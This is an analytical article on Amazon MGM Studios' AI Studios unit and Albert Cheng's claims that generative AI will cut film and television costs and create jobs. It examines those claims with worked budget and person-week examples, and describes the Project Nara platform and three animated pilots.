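# Albert Cheng's case for making film and television with AI at Amazon MGM Studios

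## Albert Cheng, Amazon's AI Studios and the basic terms

Albert Cheng heads AI Studios, a unit of Amazon MGM Studios that builds artificial intelligence tools for film and television and backs projects made with them. Amazon MGM Studios is Amazon's film and television company and makes original films and series for the Prime Video streaming service. At a conference near Los Angeles in May 2026, Cheng argued for making film and television with generative AI, which is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from instructions and examples.

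Cheng's background is mostly in the business and technology of getting television to viewers. He has a bachelor's degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an MBA from Harvard, and he worked as a strategy consultant and as an executive at Fox before spending 15 years at Disney, according to CAPE's *Albert Cheng*, a short professional biography. At Disney his teams put television episodes on iTunes in 2005 and launched the first streaming service run by a US network a year later. Amazon Studios, as the company then was, hired him as chief operating officer in 2015, with charge of business operations and software development, as TBI Vision's *Ex-Disney digital chief joins Amazon Studios* (2015) reported at the time. (TheWrap's *Amazon Consolidates Prime Video Exec Role Into Sports and Advertising* gives 2018, which looks like a slip.)

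According to TVNewsCheck, Cheng ran the studio for a few months after its head, Roy Price, left. From 2018 to 2021 he was both co-head of television and chief operating officer. He then took over Prime Video's US business, including its profit and loss. That job probably explains much of why he argues for AI largely in terms of how many shows a given budget will buy.

### AI Studios

Cheng took his current job in late August 2025, when Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM Studios, reorganized his senior staff. Cheng moved to a new post leading Amazon's investment in AI tools for filmmakers, while Jay Marine, who already ran sports and advertising, also became responsible for the US Prime Video business. TheWrap reported that Hopkins told staff he wanted faster decisions from leaders with a single area to run, and that AI was changing the business rapidly.

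Accounts differ slightly on when the unit began. A Reuters report, published by Interaksyon as *Amazon plans to use AI to speed up TV and film production* (2026), gives August 2025. Cheng said "last fall" in an interview with Masunaga (2026), *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood*. Most likely Amazon appointed Cheng first and staffed the unit later, since it did not name his senior team until about two months after his appointment.

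Cheng gives the high cost of film and television production as the reason for the unit. He told Reuters that this cost makes it hard for studios to make more films and series, and to take risks on the ones they do make. He told Masunaga that Prime Video needs more original programmes to keep subscribers watching, and that he wants to make more of them on the same budget. He also cited production time at a television trade event in early 2026, where, Broadcast reported, he said that a big series such as *Fallout* takes 24 months to produce and that a large part of the audience leaves in the meantime.

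The unit is also part of Amazon's wider push to find uses for AI in nearly every division. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and early February 2026, including some at Prime Video. Reuters reported that Amazon had cited its success with AI as one of the reasons, but Broadcast said the company had not directly tied the second round, of 16,000 cuts, to its AI investments.

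Cheng calls AI Studios a startup and keeps it small, following Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's "two pizza" rule that two pizzas should be enough to feed a team. Most of its staff are product engineers and scientists, with a smaller group from the creative and business sides. The four senior appointees came from that smaller group, and all of them already worked at Amazon. Matt Newman, who had commissioned sports documentaries and before that helped run the film division, took charge of live action, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Original Sports Content Head Matt Newman Joins AI Studios Division*. Ken Nakada, previously head of virtual production, joined him as a creative executive. Jessica Fan became head of animation, and June Lee took charge of business development and operations. By early 2026 the unit was advertising for creative executives with at least five years' experience, at salaries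 of up to $183,900.

Its engineers work on what Cheng calls "the last mile", the gap between the AI video tools that anyone can buy and the fine control that a director needs. This includes keeping a character's appearance consistent from shot to shot and making AI tools work with the software that professional artists already use. Amazon brought in outside filmmakers to help, including Robert Stromberg, who directed *Maleficent*, and Colin Brady, a former Pixar animator.

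In February 2026 Cheng announced a closed beta, a trial of unfinished software by invited outsiders, to start in March. He expected to have results to share by May. The software was Project Nara, Amazon MGM Studios' in-house AI production platform, which runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. Testers had eight weeks to make an animated short, and Amazon greenlit, or agreed to pay for, three series from the results.

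### The conference

Cheng presented those results at AI on the Lot, an annual conference on AI in entertainment. The fourth edition took place on 27 and 28 May 2026 in Culver City, on the west side of Los Angeles. Amazon MGM Studios supported the event and hosted part of it on its own studio lot. The organisers counted 2,460 attendees, up from 1,256 in 2025 and 600 in the first year, 2023 (Kay, 2026, *Hollywood experts weigh up opportunities and threats at AI conference*).

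Cheng's session opened the conference, and the creators of the three new series joined him on stage. On the same day, Amazon MGM Studios and AWS announced the GenAI Creators' Fund, which gives selected creators money and access to Project Nara. The audience applauded warmly, but Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects* pointed out that the crowd was largely AI enthusiasts and people with a stake in the technology. The applause is therefore weak evidence of what the rest of Hollywood thinks.

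### Production terms

Generative video is footage that a computer model produces from a written description, a still image or an existing clip. Many of these models are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to images, billions of them according to Fortune (2023), and the model learns to remove it. The trained model can then turn pure noise into a picture step by step, with the user's description guiding each step. A video model does this for many frames together so that each frame is consistent with the frames around it.

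A clip that looks good by itself may still be useless in a film. The next shot needs the same face, coat and room, and a model that produces the two shots separately can easily change any of them. According to TV Technology's *Amazon MGM Studios, AWS Launch the GenAI Creators’ Fund*, Amazon designed Project Nara to keep characters consistent, make motion smooth between shots and maintain continuity across shots.

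Much of the AI used in film does smaller jobs than generating scenes. A visual effects artist on *Everything Everywhere All at Once* used an AI tool to cut moving rocks out of a shot full of dust, which Fortune reported took minutes instead of the days it would have taken by hand. Ordinary software now includes tools of this kind. Lori McCreary, chief executive of the production company Revelations Entertainment, told the conference that there is now little point in asking writers whether they used AI, because so much of it is built in. This blurs the line between an "AI production" and any other, which matters for contracts and tax rules that depend on the distinction.

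One practical response is provenance tracking, a record of where each element of a work came from and who or what made it. Cheng is interested in it partly for legal reasons. He told Axios in *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) that Amazon needs human contributions at every stage of the creative process to protect its copyright, and provenance records can document those contributions. Nik Kleverov of the studio Native Foreign said at the conference that his company logs every prompt it writes so that it can show it did not refer to other people's characters and titles.

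A soundstage is a large enclosed building where crews build sets and film with controlled light and sound, unaffected by weather or traffic. A volume stage is a soundstage with large screens that show the background behind the actors during filming. Amazon has one in Culver City called Stage 15, in a 1940 building where Frank Capra shot part of *It's a Wonderful Life*. Amazon gives its floor area as 34,000 square feet. Its screens form a drum-shaped wall of 3,000 LED panels, 80 feet across and 26 feet high.

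The background on that wall is a three-dimensional scene running in Unreal Engine, software first developed for video games. Operators can change the scene while the actors perform, and can hold a sunset for as long as the director wants. With the older method, the green screen, actors perform in front of a blank colour and artists add the background afterwards. On a volume stage, the actors can see the setting, the screens cast some of the right light on them, and the camera records actors and background together. None of this requires generative AI, although a model can supply images for the wall.

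Hybrid production combines filmed actors with AI-generated settings, effects or characters. The actors may perform on a volume stage, in front of a green screen or on location, and filmmakers can introduce the generated material before, during or after the shoot. For the second season of *House of David*, a biblical drama on Prime Video, the director Jon Erwin combined live-action footage with AI-generated imagery to make battle scenes larger than he could otherwise have afforded. Fully animated projects, such as the three series from Amazon's test, have no filmed actors.

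Producers divide a film or television budget into two parts. Above-the-line spending pays for writers, directors, producers and stars, while below-the-line spending pays for crew, equipment, sets and effects. AI would save money mainly below the line, at least while studios go on paying human writers and actors as before, so a percentage saving means little unless it is clear which part of the budget it refers to. Suppose a series costs $50 million, with $20 million of that above the line. If AI halves below-the-line spending, it saves $15 million, which a producer could truthfully describe as 50 per cent of below-the-line spending or 30 per cent of the whole budget.

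Most of the jobs are also below the line. Because productions differ in size and length, the person-week, one person's work for one week, is a better measure of the work they provide than a head count. A crew of 200 working for 20 weeks comes to 4,000 person-weeks, and a crew of 50 working for 10 weeks comes to 500, so eight of the smaller productions would provide as much employment as the larger one.

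### The uncanny valley

Cheng has said he wants audiences to be unable to tell a programme made with AI from one made without it. For anything that shows a realistic human face, a long-standing obstacle is the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost, but not quite, human.

Masahiro Mori, a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, described the uncanny valley in a 1970 essay for a magazine that Esso published in Japan. Hardly anyone noticed it at the time, and the first English version he approved was Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*. Mori describes a graph whose horizontal axis shows how closely a thing resembles a human being and whose vertical axis shows how much affinity people feel for it. The line climbs at first, drops steeply just short of full likeness to a point below zero, where people feel revulsion, and then rises to its highest point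 at a healthy living person.

He places an industrial robot arm near the origin because it looks like a machine and nobody feels much for it. A toy robot with a face and limbs is partway up the first hill, and children grow attached to it. A realistic prosthetic hand, with wrinkles and fingerprints, is near the bottom of the valley. It passes for real until somebody shakes it and finds it cold and limp. Puppets from the Japanese *bunraku* theatre look less realistic than the hand up close, but they are much higher on the curve because the audience sits some way off and their movements, down to the eyes, are close to a person's.

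Movement makes the curve steeper, making appealing things more appealing and eerie things more eerie. Mori mentions a robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka that had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. Its designer said its smile turned creepy if the muscles moved at half speed. If Mori is right, a generated face that looks convincing in a still picture could stop being convincing once it starts to talk. He advised designers to stop at the first peak and make things likeable without making them lifelike. Cartoon animation has in effect always done this, so a cartoon duck would be a much safer subject for AI than a photorealistic actor.

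Mori drew his curve from intuition, without measurements. He told Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, that he had disliked wax figures since childhood, that prosthetic hands gave him the same feeling, and that he had meant the essay more as advice to robot designers than as a scientific statement. Later writers have often been less careful. *No Place for Robots*, a critical reading of the Japanese original, criticises the way the hypothesis has come to be treated almost as a natural law. It is safer to use "the valley" as a name for a reaction that many viewers recognise, and to leave open how strong that reaction is and whether a given AI video provokes it.

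### Cheng's thesis

Cheng argues that generative AI, used by experienced people, is now good enough for professional film and television, and that it can cut the cost of a show to between a half and a fifth of the usual figure. He argues that studios would spend the savings on more shows, which would create more jobs in total even though each crew was smaller. Because so much of this work can happen on a soundstage, he thinks it could also bring production back to Los Angeles, especially if California extended its tax incentives to AI-assisted work.

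## What Cheng argued about cost, speed, quality and jobs

Cheng made his argument in pieces, in interviews and at industry events between February and May 2026. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. Film and television cost so much that studios make fewer titles than they would like and take fewer risks on them. Cheng offers this as a description of the business today.
2. AI can bring a show down to half its usual cost, or even to almost a fifth. This is a forecast.
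3. A studio that keeps its total spending the same can then make more shows. That is simple arithmetic if costs do fall, but it is a forecast that the studio will go on spending as much.
4. Crews can do the work on soundstages in Los Angeles, so productions need not go to London. Some productions already work this way. That many more will do so is a forecast.
5. Each crew is smaller, but productions become so much more numerous that the total number of jobs rises. This is also a forecast.
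6. The results are good enough when skilled people direct the tools. Cheng presents this as already true.

Cheng's other claims depend on his claim about quality, because cheap shows that nobody wants to watch would not keep people employed for long.

### From February to May 2026

The first version of Cheng's argument is in the 4 February Reuters interview on Interaksyon. He began by citing high costs, then said AI could speed up the work without replacing what people bring to it. Amazon gave the battle scenes in *House of David* as an example. Cheng did not quantify the savings.

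On the same day, according to NATPE Global's *AI in Action*, he joined Jon Erwin, who directed those scenes, on a panel at the NATPE television trade event. He made his complaint about 24-month productions there, and Broadcast reported that he called gaps that long between seasons economically unviable. His case in February therefore rested on speed as much as on cost, and he made only a modest claim about jobs, that AI was an enhancement and not a replacement.

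In March, Cheng told Axios that Amazon could make five films for what it would typically spend on one. He said Amazon was already using the time and money it saved to make more programmes, but he did not say how much it had saved or which programmes the savings had funded. At the time, the studio was using AI to map out scenes before filming and to help with effects afterwards.

According to accounts from May, Cheng said in his talk at AI on the Lot that AI could bring production back to Los Angeles, and he asked the audience to press for tax incentives that suit smaller crews. His claim about jobs had also become stronger. Agence France-Presse's *Amazon greenlights AI-generated shows for children* (2026) reports that he told the conference AI will not eliminate jobs, because lower costs and shorter schedules will allow more productions. Soon afterwards he told Samantha Masunaga of the *Los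 Angeles Times* that AI creates more jobs, and different types of jobs.

At best, Cheng's reasoning supports the promise that there will be more jobs in total. It doesn't support the promise that no jobs will disappear, because an effects artist could lose her job even in a year when the industry hired more people than ever.

### The cost range

Masunaga asked Cheng how far AI could reduce a show's budget. Cheng said he thought it could get a show to "half the cost, [or] to almost a fifth of the cost", which would give a studio between two and nearly five shows for the price of one. The five-for-one figure he had given Axios in March was therefore the optimistic end of the range he gave in May.

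Cheng gave no baseline. He did not say whether he had in mind a children's cartoon or a live-action drama with horses and stars, which have very different budgets, or whether he meant the whole budget or only the below-the-line part. He also did not say whether he was comparing the new cost with the actual bill for an earlier season or with an estimate of what the same pictures would have cost by older methods. Such an estimate can overstate AI's savings by counting scenes the producer could never have afforded to film, such as a battle with ten thousand soldiers.

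The lower figure, a fifth of the usual cost, is especially hard to reach for a show with expensive talent. Suppose that the people above the line (writers, directors, producers and stars) take 30 per cent of a budget and that their pay does not change. Even if everything else were free, the show would still cost 30 per cent of the original budget. Halving the cost would mean cutting everything else from 70 per cent of the original budget to 20 per cent, a reduction of about 71 per cent. Cheng told Axios that Amazon will always use human writers, actors and directors. Reaching a fifth therefore seems to require either a show that spends very little on people above the line, as some animation does, or lower pay for them.

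Others in the business agree with Cheng that costs are high but are less sure that AI will lower them. Fortune (2025) quoted Kevin Mayer, a former Disney executive, as saying that film and television with high production values are expensive and getting more so, and that you can't depend on AI too much. Mayer was talking about the tools of mid-2025, and newer ones are better. Jennifer Turner, a former executive at Sony's TriStar Television, told the magazine that costs had risen so much because streaming services were competing with each other. If they compete partly by bidding for the same stars and stories, cheaper effects will not bring those prices down.

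Companies that use AI in their existing routines also report much smaller gains than Cheng's. McKinsey's *What AI could mean for film and TV production* found that early adopters were improving productivity by a mid-single-digit percentage across pre-production, and by more in certain genres. A team that is 5 per cent more productive does the same work for about 95 per cent of the cost. The producer Lori McCreary said in Screen Daily's *AI On The Lot* that AI can take days off the development process and help her get more projects greenlit. Cheng makes the same argument on a much larger scale.

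None of this refutes Cheng. McKinsey's figure covers one phase of production at companies that have mostly added AI to their existing methods, whereas he is talking about shows planned around AI from the start. But cutting costs to 50 or 20 per cent of the original is a far larger saving than cutting them to 95 per cent, and "I think we can" is weak evidence for it. Settling the question would require budgets from finished shows, including computing costs.

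### Speed

Cheng told Axios that a crew can shoot something and see "near-final visuals the same day". On an ordinary volume stage, artists have to prepare the backgrounds before the shoot, which takes months according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*. On a green-screen shoot, the crew has to wait until afterwards to see the backgrounds in place. Generative AI can change a background almost in real time, for example by adding a few people to a street or moving the scene to another time of day.

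A director who sees a nearly finished picture during the shoot can notice that the background looks wrong, or that an actor is looking at the wrong part of it, and do another take while the cast is still in costume. Finding the same mistake months later means calling everybody back or paying artists to hide it.

It is less clear how much this would shorten the 24-month gap between seasons, because effects are only part of the schedule. If, hypothetically, effects and editing took nine of the 24 months and AI halved that time, the series would still take 19.5 months. To get it down to 12, the studio would also have to write, cast, build and shoot faster, or do more of these things at the same time. The pilots from Amazon's eight-week test were animated shorts, so they are weak evidence about a series like *Fallout*.

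A production pays most of its crew for their time, so finishing in half the weeks saves money largely by paying people for fewer weeks. Cheng's argument about jobs is therefore harder to defend when the faster schedule is also part of his argument about cost.

### Quality

Cheng's standard for quality, as he said in February, is that viewers should not notice a difference. In May he also claimed that the technology is getting past the uncanny valley. The headline of Hayes's article, *Amazon MGM Studios VP Albert Cheng*, describes AI as already beyond it, while the article's one-line description describes the industry as still moving beyond it. Only the headline's claim would mean that generated human faces no longer trouble viewers.

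The three shows he presented that day were animated children's series, which largely avoid the problem, so they could not serve as a test of either version. Viewer studies would be needed to show whether audiences accept realistic AI footage.

Cheng repeatedly said that skilled people must direct the tools. He told Masunaga it is "absolutely not true" that AI makes people unnecessary, since it cannot make decisions and somebody has to answer for the result. He was a little more worried at the conference, where Agence France-Presse quoted him as saying that "AI is addictive" and that people should not let their brains go to waste.

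This is reasonable, but it makes the claim about quality hard to disprove, because a bad show can be blamed on the users' lack of skill while a good one is taken as evidence that the tools are ready. A fairer test would be to name the team and budget in advance and then see what viewers think of the show.

The condition also limits the savings, because experienced people are expensive and Cheng expects AI to make them more valuable. A studio that cut a crew too far would lose the people who, by his account, make the result worth watching. Many experienced people learned their trade in junior jobs on large crews, so small crews of veterans might work very well for ten years and then become hard to staff.

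### More jobs or more work?

Masunaga pointed out that Cheng had mentioned crews of more than 100 people on some of the new productions, and that past crews would have been much larger. Cheng answered that Amazon would make more productions and make them faster. He said jobs would turn over faster, so there would be more of them in total.

The number of jobs can rise while the total amount of work falls, as in this example with invented figures. A conventional series costs $60 million and employs 300 people for 50 weeks, or 15,000 person-weeks. AI cuts the cost of a series to $12 million, and the studio spends the same $60 million on five of them. Each employs 100 people for 20 weeks, so the five series provide 500 jobs but only 10,000 person-weeks of work.

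The number of jobs rises from 300 to 500, as Cheng predicts, but the five series together provide 10,000 person-weeks of work, a third less than the one they replaced. Each new job lasts 20 weeks instead of 50, so a camera assistant would need two and a half of them in a row to work as long as before. The 500 jobs would keep only 200 people busy for 50 weeks.

To get back to 15,000 person-weeks of work, the studio would have to make 7.5 of the new series. They would cost $90 million in total, 50% more than it spent before.

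Other assumptions give Cheng the result he wants. The table compares several cases, with everyone earning an invented $2,000 a week.

| Invented case | Shows | People and weeks per show | Jobs | Person-weeks | Total spending | Share spent on pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conventional series | 1 | 300 for 50 | 300 | 15,000 | $60 million | 50% |
| A fifth of the cost | 5 | 100 for 20 | 500 | 10,000 | $60 million | 33% |
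| A fifth of the cost, longer schedule | 5 | 100 for 30 | 500 | 15,000 | $60 million | 50% |
| A fifth of the cost, longer schedule and larger crew | 5 | 120 for 30 | 600 | 18,000 | $60 million | 60% |
| Half the cost | 2 | 200 for 40 | 400 | 16,000 | $60 million | 53% |
| A fifth of the cost, higher total spending | 7.5 | 100 for 20 | 750 | 15,000 | $90 million | 33% |
| A fifth of the cost, studio keeps half the savings | 3 | 100 for 20 | 300 | 6,000 | $36 million | 33% |

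Total pay is total spending multiplied by the share of it that goes to labour. Dividing total pay by the average weekly wage gives the number of person-weeks:

person-weeks = total spending × labour share ÷ average weekly pay

With spending fixed at $60 million, workers on the conventional series earn $30 million, while those on the five cheap ones earn $20 million in total, because labour's share of the budget falls from a half to a third. Dividing the same money among more shows cannot raise total pay unless a larger share of it goes to workers.

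If spending is fixed, the total amount of work falls when work per show falls faster than cost per show. In the first of the five-show cases, cost per show fell to 20 per cent of the original and work per show to about 13 per cent.

Whether the labour share rises or falls depends largely on what AI replaces. If AI mainly saves on flights, hotels, location fees and building materials, the labour share can rise and Cheng may well be right. If it mainly replaces the work of effects artists, set builders and extras, the labour share falls and part of the difference goes to computing. Some of the money spent on software and data centres becomes wages, but mostly in other industries. Cheng has not published the breakdown that would show which saving is larger.

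Cheng also expects experienced people to become more valuable, which further complicates the calculation. Suppose that five cheap series do put half their budgets into pay, but that workers who are good with the tools now earn $3,000 a week. The $30 million then buys 10,000 person-weeks instead of 15,000. Those who get the work earn more, but there is less work overall.

Cheng's conclusion probably has the best chance of being right if total spending rises. His argument about speed is one reason it might. If seasons arrive sooner and fewer viewers lose interest, each series is worth more to Amazon, which then has a reason to pay for more of them. Cheaper production could also let in companies that cannot afford to make a series today. Cheng hopes for something like this, and told Axios that AI could allow more individuals to run what amounts to their own studio.

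Jon Erwin made a similar case at the same conference. Asked about people who fear for their jobs in Los Angeles, he replied, "What jobs?", and argued that AI makes it possible to greenlight projects that would never have existed otherwise, TheWrap reported. This is a good argument for a show that could not have been made by conventional means, because all the work on it is extra, but it does not apply to a studio that replaces its existing series with cheaper ones. Erwin also said that his series *The Old Stories: Moses* employs 600 people in the city, but the amount of work is unclear without knowing how many weeks they work.

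### Soundstages and London

Cheng told Masunaga that AI production can happen on a soundstage and that "we don't need to go to London". When software generates a desert or a medieval town, a production has less reason to travel to a place that looks like one. Hayes reported Cheng as saying that a huge benefit of AI is getting television back onto the Los Angeles stages and making more of it there.

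However, London has soundstages too. If a crew can make a show on any well-equipped stage, scenery is no longer a reason to leave Los Angeles or to come back. The choice then depends on price, where the experienced people live and tax incentives.

Making shows cheaper does not by itself close the price gap between two cities. If Los Angeles is 20 per cent more expensive, a studio pays $12 million extra to make one $60 million series there, or $2.4 million extra on each of five $12 million series, which is also $12 million in total. AI would narrow the gap only if it cut the costs that differ most between the cities. This is presumably why Cheng also asks for incentives.

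In one respect, the case for jobs in Los Angeles is stronger than the case for jobs overall. Suppose the hypothetical $60 million series would have been made in London, and the five cheaper ones are made in Los Angeles instead. Los Angeles would gain 10,000 person-weeks of work, but London would lose 15,000, for a net loss of 5,000. The gain would matter in Los Angeles County, which has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to Duke University.

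### Amazon's interests

Amazon stands to gain from this argument in at least two ways. It commissions shows, so it benefits when they cost less. It also sells computing through AWS, and Project Nara runs on AWS. When a production spends less on sets and more on generated images, some of the money can therefore move from the crew's wages to another part of Amazon. A rival studio that adopted similar tools might also become an AWS customer.

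Amazon has money at stake in AI well beyond film. Gil (2026), in *Amazon MGM Studios Backs Out of Sam Altman Biopic*, puts its partnership with OpenAI at $50 billion. Amazon also has its own volume stage in Culver City and hosted the conference where Cheng spoke. Cheng runs a unit meant to show that AI tools are worth paying for.

Amazon's financial interest does not make Cheng's argument wrong. The company has good reason to find out what the tools can do, because it would waste its own money if it deceived itself about costs. It also has a real interest in keeping people involved, because it needs human contributions to protect its copyright. However, copyright law does not require a crew of any particular size.

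The more practical worry is that Amazon's accounting could make a series look cheaper than it would be for an independent producer who paid market rates for everything. Amazon sets the price when one part of the company buys computing from another, so it could charge a show less than the market rate. It could also leave the salaries of AI Studios' engineers out of the show's budget. There is no evidence that Amazon has done either, but any cost figure it provides should be accompanied by a list of what is included.

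### Where the savings go

Cheng's conclusion about jobs depends on Amazon committing to spend its savings on more production, and so far the company has expressed only an intention. Cheng told Masunaga that making more shows for the same money is "ultimately what we want". He is probably sincere, but he does not set Amazon's budget, and Amazon could instead keep the savings as profit or spend them on sports rights. In the last case in the table, the studio keeps half of its savings and makes three series instead of one, but the amount of work still drops by 60 per cent.

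Subscribers' limited free time may also restrict how many titles are worth making, since a fifth new series is likely to attract less additional viewing than the first. At some point, it would make more sense for Amazon to stop adding titles, even cheap ones, and either keep the money or spend more on its existing titles.

Amazon's recent record with films suggests that this is a real possibility. It bought the film studio MGM in 2022, and Amazon (2026) compares the five years before the purchase with 2022 to 2026. The two companies together released 122 films in the earlier period, at a production cost of $2.6 billion. Amazon expects to have released 133 in the later one, at a cost of $5.22 billion. Spending doubled while the number of films rose by 9 per cent, so the average cost of a film rose from about $21 million to about $39 million. At the old average, the same money would have paid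 for about 245 films.

The comparison covers films but not series, its figures do not appear to be adjusted for inflation, the pandemic fell in the earlier period, and most of the later period came before AI Studios existed. It also shows what Amazon did when it chose to spend more, and the company might act differently if each film became cheaper to make. Still, when Amazon had much more to spend, it put nearly all of the increase into more expensive films.

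Amazon presents that increase as good for workers because, it says, production costs reflect the money paid to actors, carpenters, camera operators and everyone else on a film. That argument is hard to reconcile with Cheng's case. If production costs are mainly people's pay, then people earn far less from a show made at a fifth of the cost, and Amazon would have to make about five times as many shows to keep total pay the same.

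## Three animated pilots made with Project Nara

The three children's cartoons that Amazon announced on 27 May 2026 began as pilots, the samples that help a studio decide whether to order a series. The pilots are useful evidence about speed, but not about Cheng's cost claims, because Amazon published no budgets.

### The fund and the three series

All three pilots came through the GenAI Creators' Fund. According to TV Technology, the fund helps professional filmmakers work out how to use generative AI on a production. It also gives people with huge online audiences who have never had professional tools grants to make shorts and proofs of concept. The studio and AWS advise startups that build production software, and can try that software on real productions.

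The fund also lets Amazon test Nara. Cheng told Masunaga that Amazon wanted to invest in creators willing to try the tools, and to get their feedback. TheWrap's *Amazon Bolsters AI Production With 3 Animated Series Orders* pointed out that only Amazon MGM Studios and the creators it selects can use Nara. Outsiders cannot test it, so nearly everything known about it comes from Amazon.

*Punky Duck* had the best-known creator, Jorge R. Gutierrez, who directed the animated film *The Book of Life* and created *Maya and the Three* for Netflix. The series was to follow a punk duck and his friend Smiley Cat through a wildly exaggerated Los Angeles, with alien invasions and telenovela-style family drama. Gutierrez dropped out two days after the announcement, following an online backlash.

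*Love, Diana Music Hunters* comes from Albie Hecht, a former president of entertainment at Nickelodeon. He is now chief content officer of pocket.watch, a company that builds shows and products around young YouTube stars. One of them is Diana, whom Amazon calls the most followed girl on YouTube. In the series, a young K-pop band travels to Planet Goo, where it must give a concert to bring back music and save the aliens.

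*Cupcake & Friends*, about a cupcake at an eventful sleepover, comes from BuzzFeed Studios, part of the online media company BuzzFeed. Loryn Brantz, who created the cupcake character, has protested against the series, according to Creative Bloq's *KPop Demon Hunters fans are fuming over Amazon’s AI animation mockbuster*.

Cheng has said that lower costs would let Amazon take more creative risks, and *Punky Duck* was the best example of such a risk. In a statement to Cartoon Brew's *Amazon Unveils Its First GenAI Animation Projects*, Gutierrez said that taking a chance on an original "feels like a miracle these days". The other two series are built on characters who already existed online, which may be sensible for a streaming service but is not especially daring.

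Cheng told Variety that all the projects involve human actors and voice talent, according to The Decoder's *Amazon builds its own AI production platform*. This should reassure voice actors, but it doesn't cover the designers, storyboard artists and animators, who are most of the people who make a cartoon. Amazon did not disclose the size of the grants, and its announcement did not give the length of the pilots or the number of episodes it had ordered.

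### Why characters change between shots

Animators routinely keep a cartoon duck's appearance consistent from shot to shot. In hand-drawn work, they follow a model sheet, a page of drawings that sets the character's proportions, colours and expressions. In computer animation, they reuse the same digital puppet in every shot.

A video model normally has no such puppet. It generates each clip from scratch, and a prompt such as "a duck with a green mohawk and a leather jacket" could describe thousands of different ducks. Clips also tend to be short, because the computing needed to keep frames consistent rises steeply with the number of frames.

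Using the same prompt every time would not solve this, because a story needs the duck to run in one shot and sit down in the next. AWS warns in *Build character consistent storyboards using Amazon Nova in Amazon Bedrock* that even small changes to a prompt or a model's settings can produce a very different picture.

Continuity also depends on facts that are not in the new shot. If the duck broke his guitar a minute ago, it should still be broken. If he ran off the right side of the screen, he should usually come in from the left. A person or another program has to give the model this information.

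An impressive ten-second clip is poor evidence that the same model can make a series, because small error rates add up over an episode. An 11-minute cartoon with a cut every four seconds has 165 shots. If the model gets the characters right in 95 per cent of them, about eight shots will be wrong, and the chance of getting all 165 right is roughly one in 5,000.

Artists can reduce the errors by giving the model reference pictures, or by fine-tuning it, which means further training an existing model on a small set of examples. In the second part of its guide, AWS took frames from *Picchu*, a short by its animation team FuzzyPixel, and fine-tuned a model on the main character, Mayu, and her mother. The model could then draw storyboard ideas for sequels. Sequels are a fairly easy case because the pictures already exist, while artists working on a new show have to make them first.

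FuzzyPixel had trouble when it tried something similar on *Flicker*, an original short. The artists made the key art, 3D characters, props and settings by hand, and expected AI models to turn these into finished pictures very quickly. According to Amazon's *How Animated Short Flicker Came to Life*, the director, Cris Fudge, found "always random drift in the AI output", and the team spent more and more time cleaning up mistakes. Seungbae Bang, a scientist at the studio, then found a way to match the model's output to each character's rig, the digital skeleton that animators use to pose it. This gave the artists more exact control over poses and significantly reduced the drift, though Fudge does not claim it disappeared.

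Amazon published this account to promote the film, so its admission that the tools weren't ready is fairly credible. The account omits how long *Flicker* took and whether the team used Nara.

### One shot through Nara

Cheng says creators often complain that "AI will not do what you want it to do", and he thinks this is because current generators were built for social media. Amazon has described Nara's features but hasn't published a worked example, so the following shot is invented. In it, the singer in *Love, Diana Music Hunters* steps off her spaceship onto Planet Goo, carrying a guitar she broke in the previous scene.

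The artists start with a design for the singer and a storyboard drawing of the shot. They can work in software they already know, since Nara connects to Maya and Blender, which are for 3D modelling and animation, and to Unreal Engine. It also connects to Nuke, which combines separate layers into one image, and to Adobe's drawing and editing programs. If the artists have built the singer as a 3D character, they can pose her before they use any AI model.

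An AI agent, software that carries out a task in several steps and can operate other programs, can then help prepare the request. Amazon says Nara's agents carry the full creative context of a production, so the agent should have details such as the broken guitar, the colour of the goo and the direction the ship was facing. It can add these to the artist's instructions. This is the part of Nara that deals most directly with continuity, and it will work only if the details are complete and the video model follows them.

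Nara next sends the job to whichever model is best for the task. It might use an outside video model for the singer's walk, because that model is good at movement, and an in-house model for a close-up of her face. Amazon can also add better models as they appear, without asking artists to learn a new system each time.

If Nara chooses the best model for each shot, the walk and the close-up could each look good alone but not match, because two models may draw the goo differently. To avoid this, Nara would have to account for the neighbouring shots when it picks a model, or another tool would have to even out the differences afterwards. Amazon has not explained how it handles this.

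Amazon trained the in-house models on the studio's films and series. It has not said whether it built them from scratch or fine-tuned existing models. Fine-tuning seems more likely, because a studio's catalogue is small compared with the material developers use to train a general video model. A model could learn something about lighting and camera movement from old films, but it needs the artists' designs to learn what a new singer looks like.

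The finished clip goes back to a shared workspace, where the team can comment on it and follow its progress. If the clip shows the guitar intact when it should be broken, an artist can ask for another version or fix it by hand in Nuke. How much time Nara saves depends heavily on how often clips need such corrections, and Amazon has not published a figure.

Nara also keeps a provenance record throughout. For this shot, the record could show that one artist drew the singer, a particular model generated the landscape and another artist repaired the guitar.

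Amazon also claims that "compounding intelligence" will make each production faster than the last. This could mean that a team can reuse characters and sets, as ordinary animators do, or that Nara learns from artists' corrections. The first three pilots cannot show whether later productions will be faster. Another feature saves data from live-action sets, which would be useful for hybrid productions but not for cartoons.

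### Five weeks, eight weeks or two months

Masunaga reported that Amazon gave each of the three teams eight weeks for its pilot, but Variety reported five, according to The Decoder's summary. Either would fit into the roughly 12 weeks between the start of March, when Amazon planned to open the trial, and the announcement. The eight weeks may include three for learning the software and preparing the story, and five for production, but this is a guess.

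Gutierrez gave a third figure, saying that *Punky Duck* "went to greenlight in two months from my first pitch", which is just under nine weeks. If he spent eight of those weeks making the short, Amazon had less than a week to hear his pitch, choose it, watch the result and order a series. A five-week pilot would leave nearly four weeks, so his account fits the shorter schedule better, if he was counting carefully and "greenlight" meant the series order.

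Animated pilots have no standard schedule, but making one with conventional methods commonly takes from several months to a year after the studio approves a script. Either of Amazon's figures would be fast by comparison, but only for a pilot of similar length and complexity. Television cartoons often run for 11 or 22 minutes, and an "animated short" could be much shorter. A team that makes 11 minutes of animation in five weeks produces 132 seconds a week, almost nine times as much as the 15 seconds a week from a team that makes two minutes in eight weeks.

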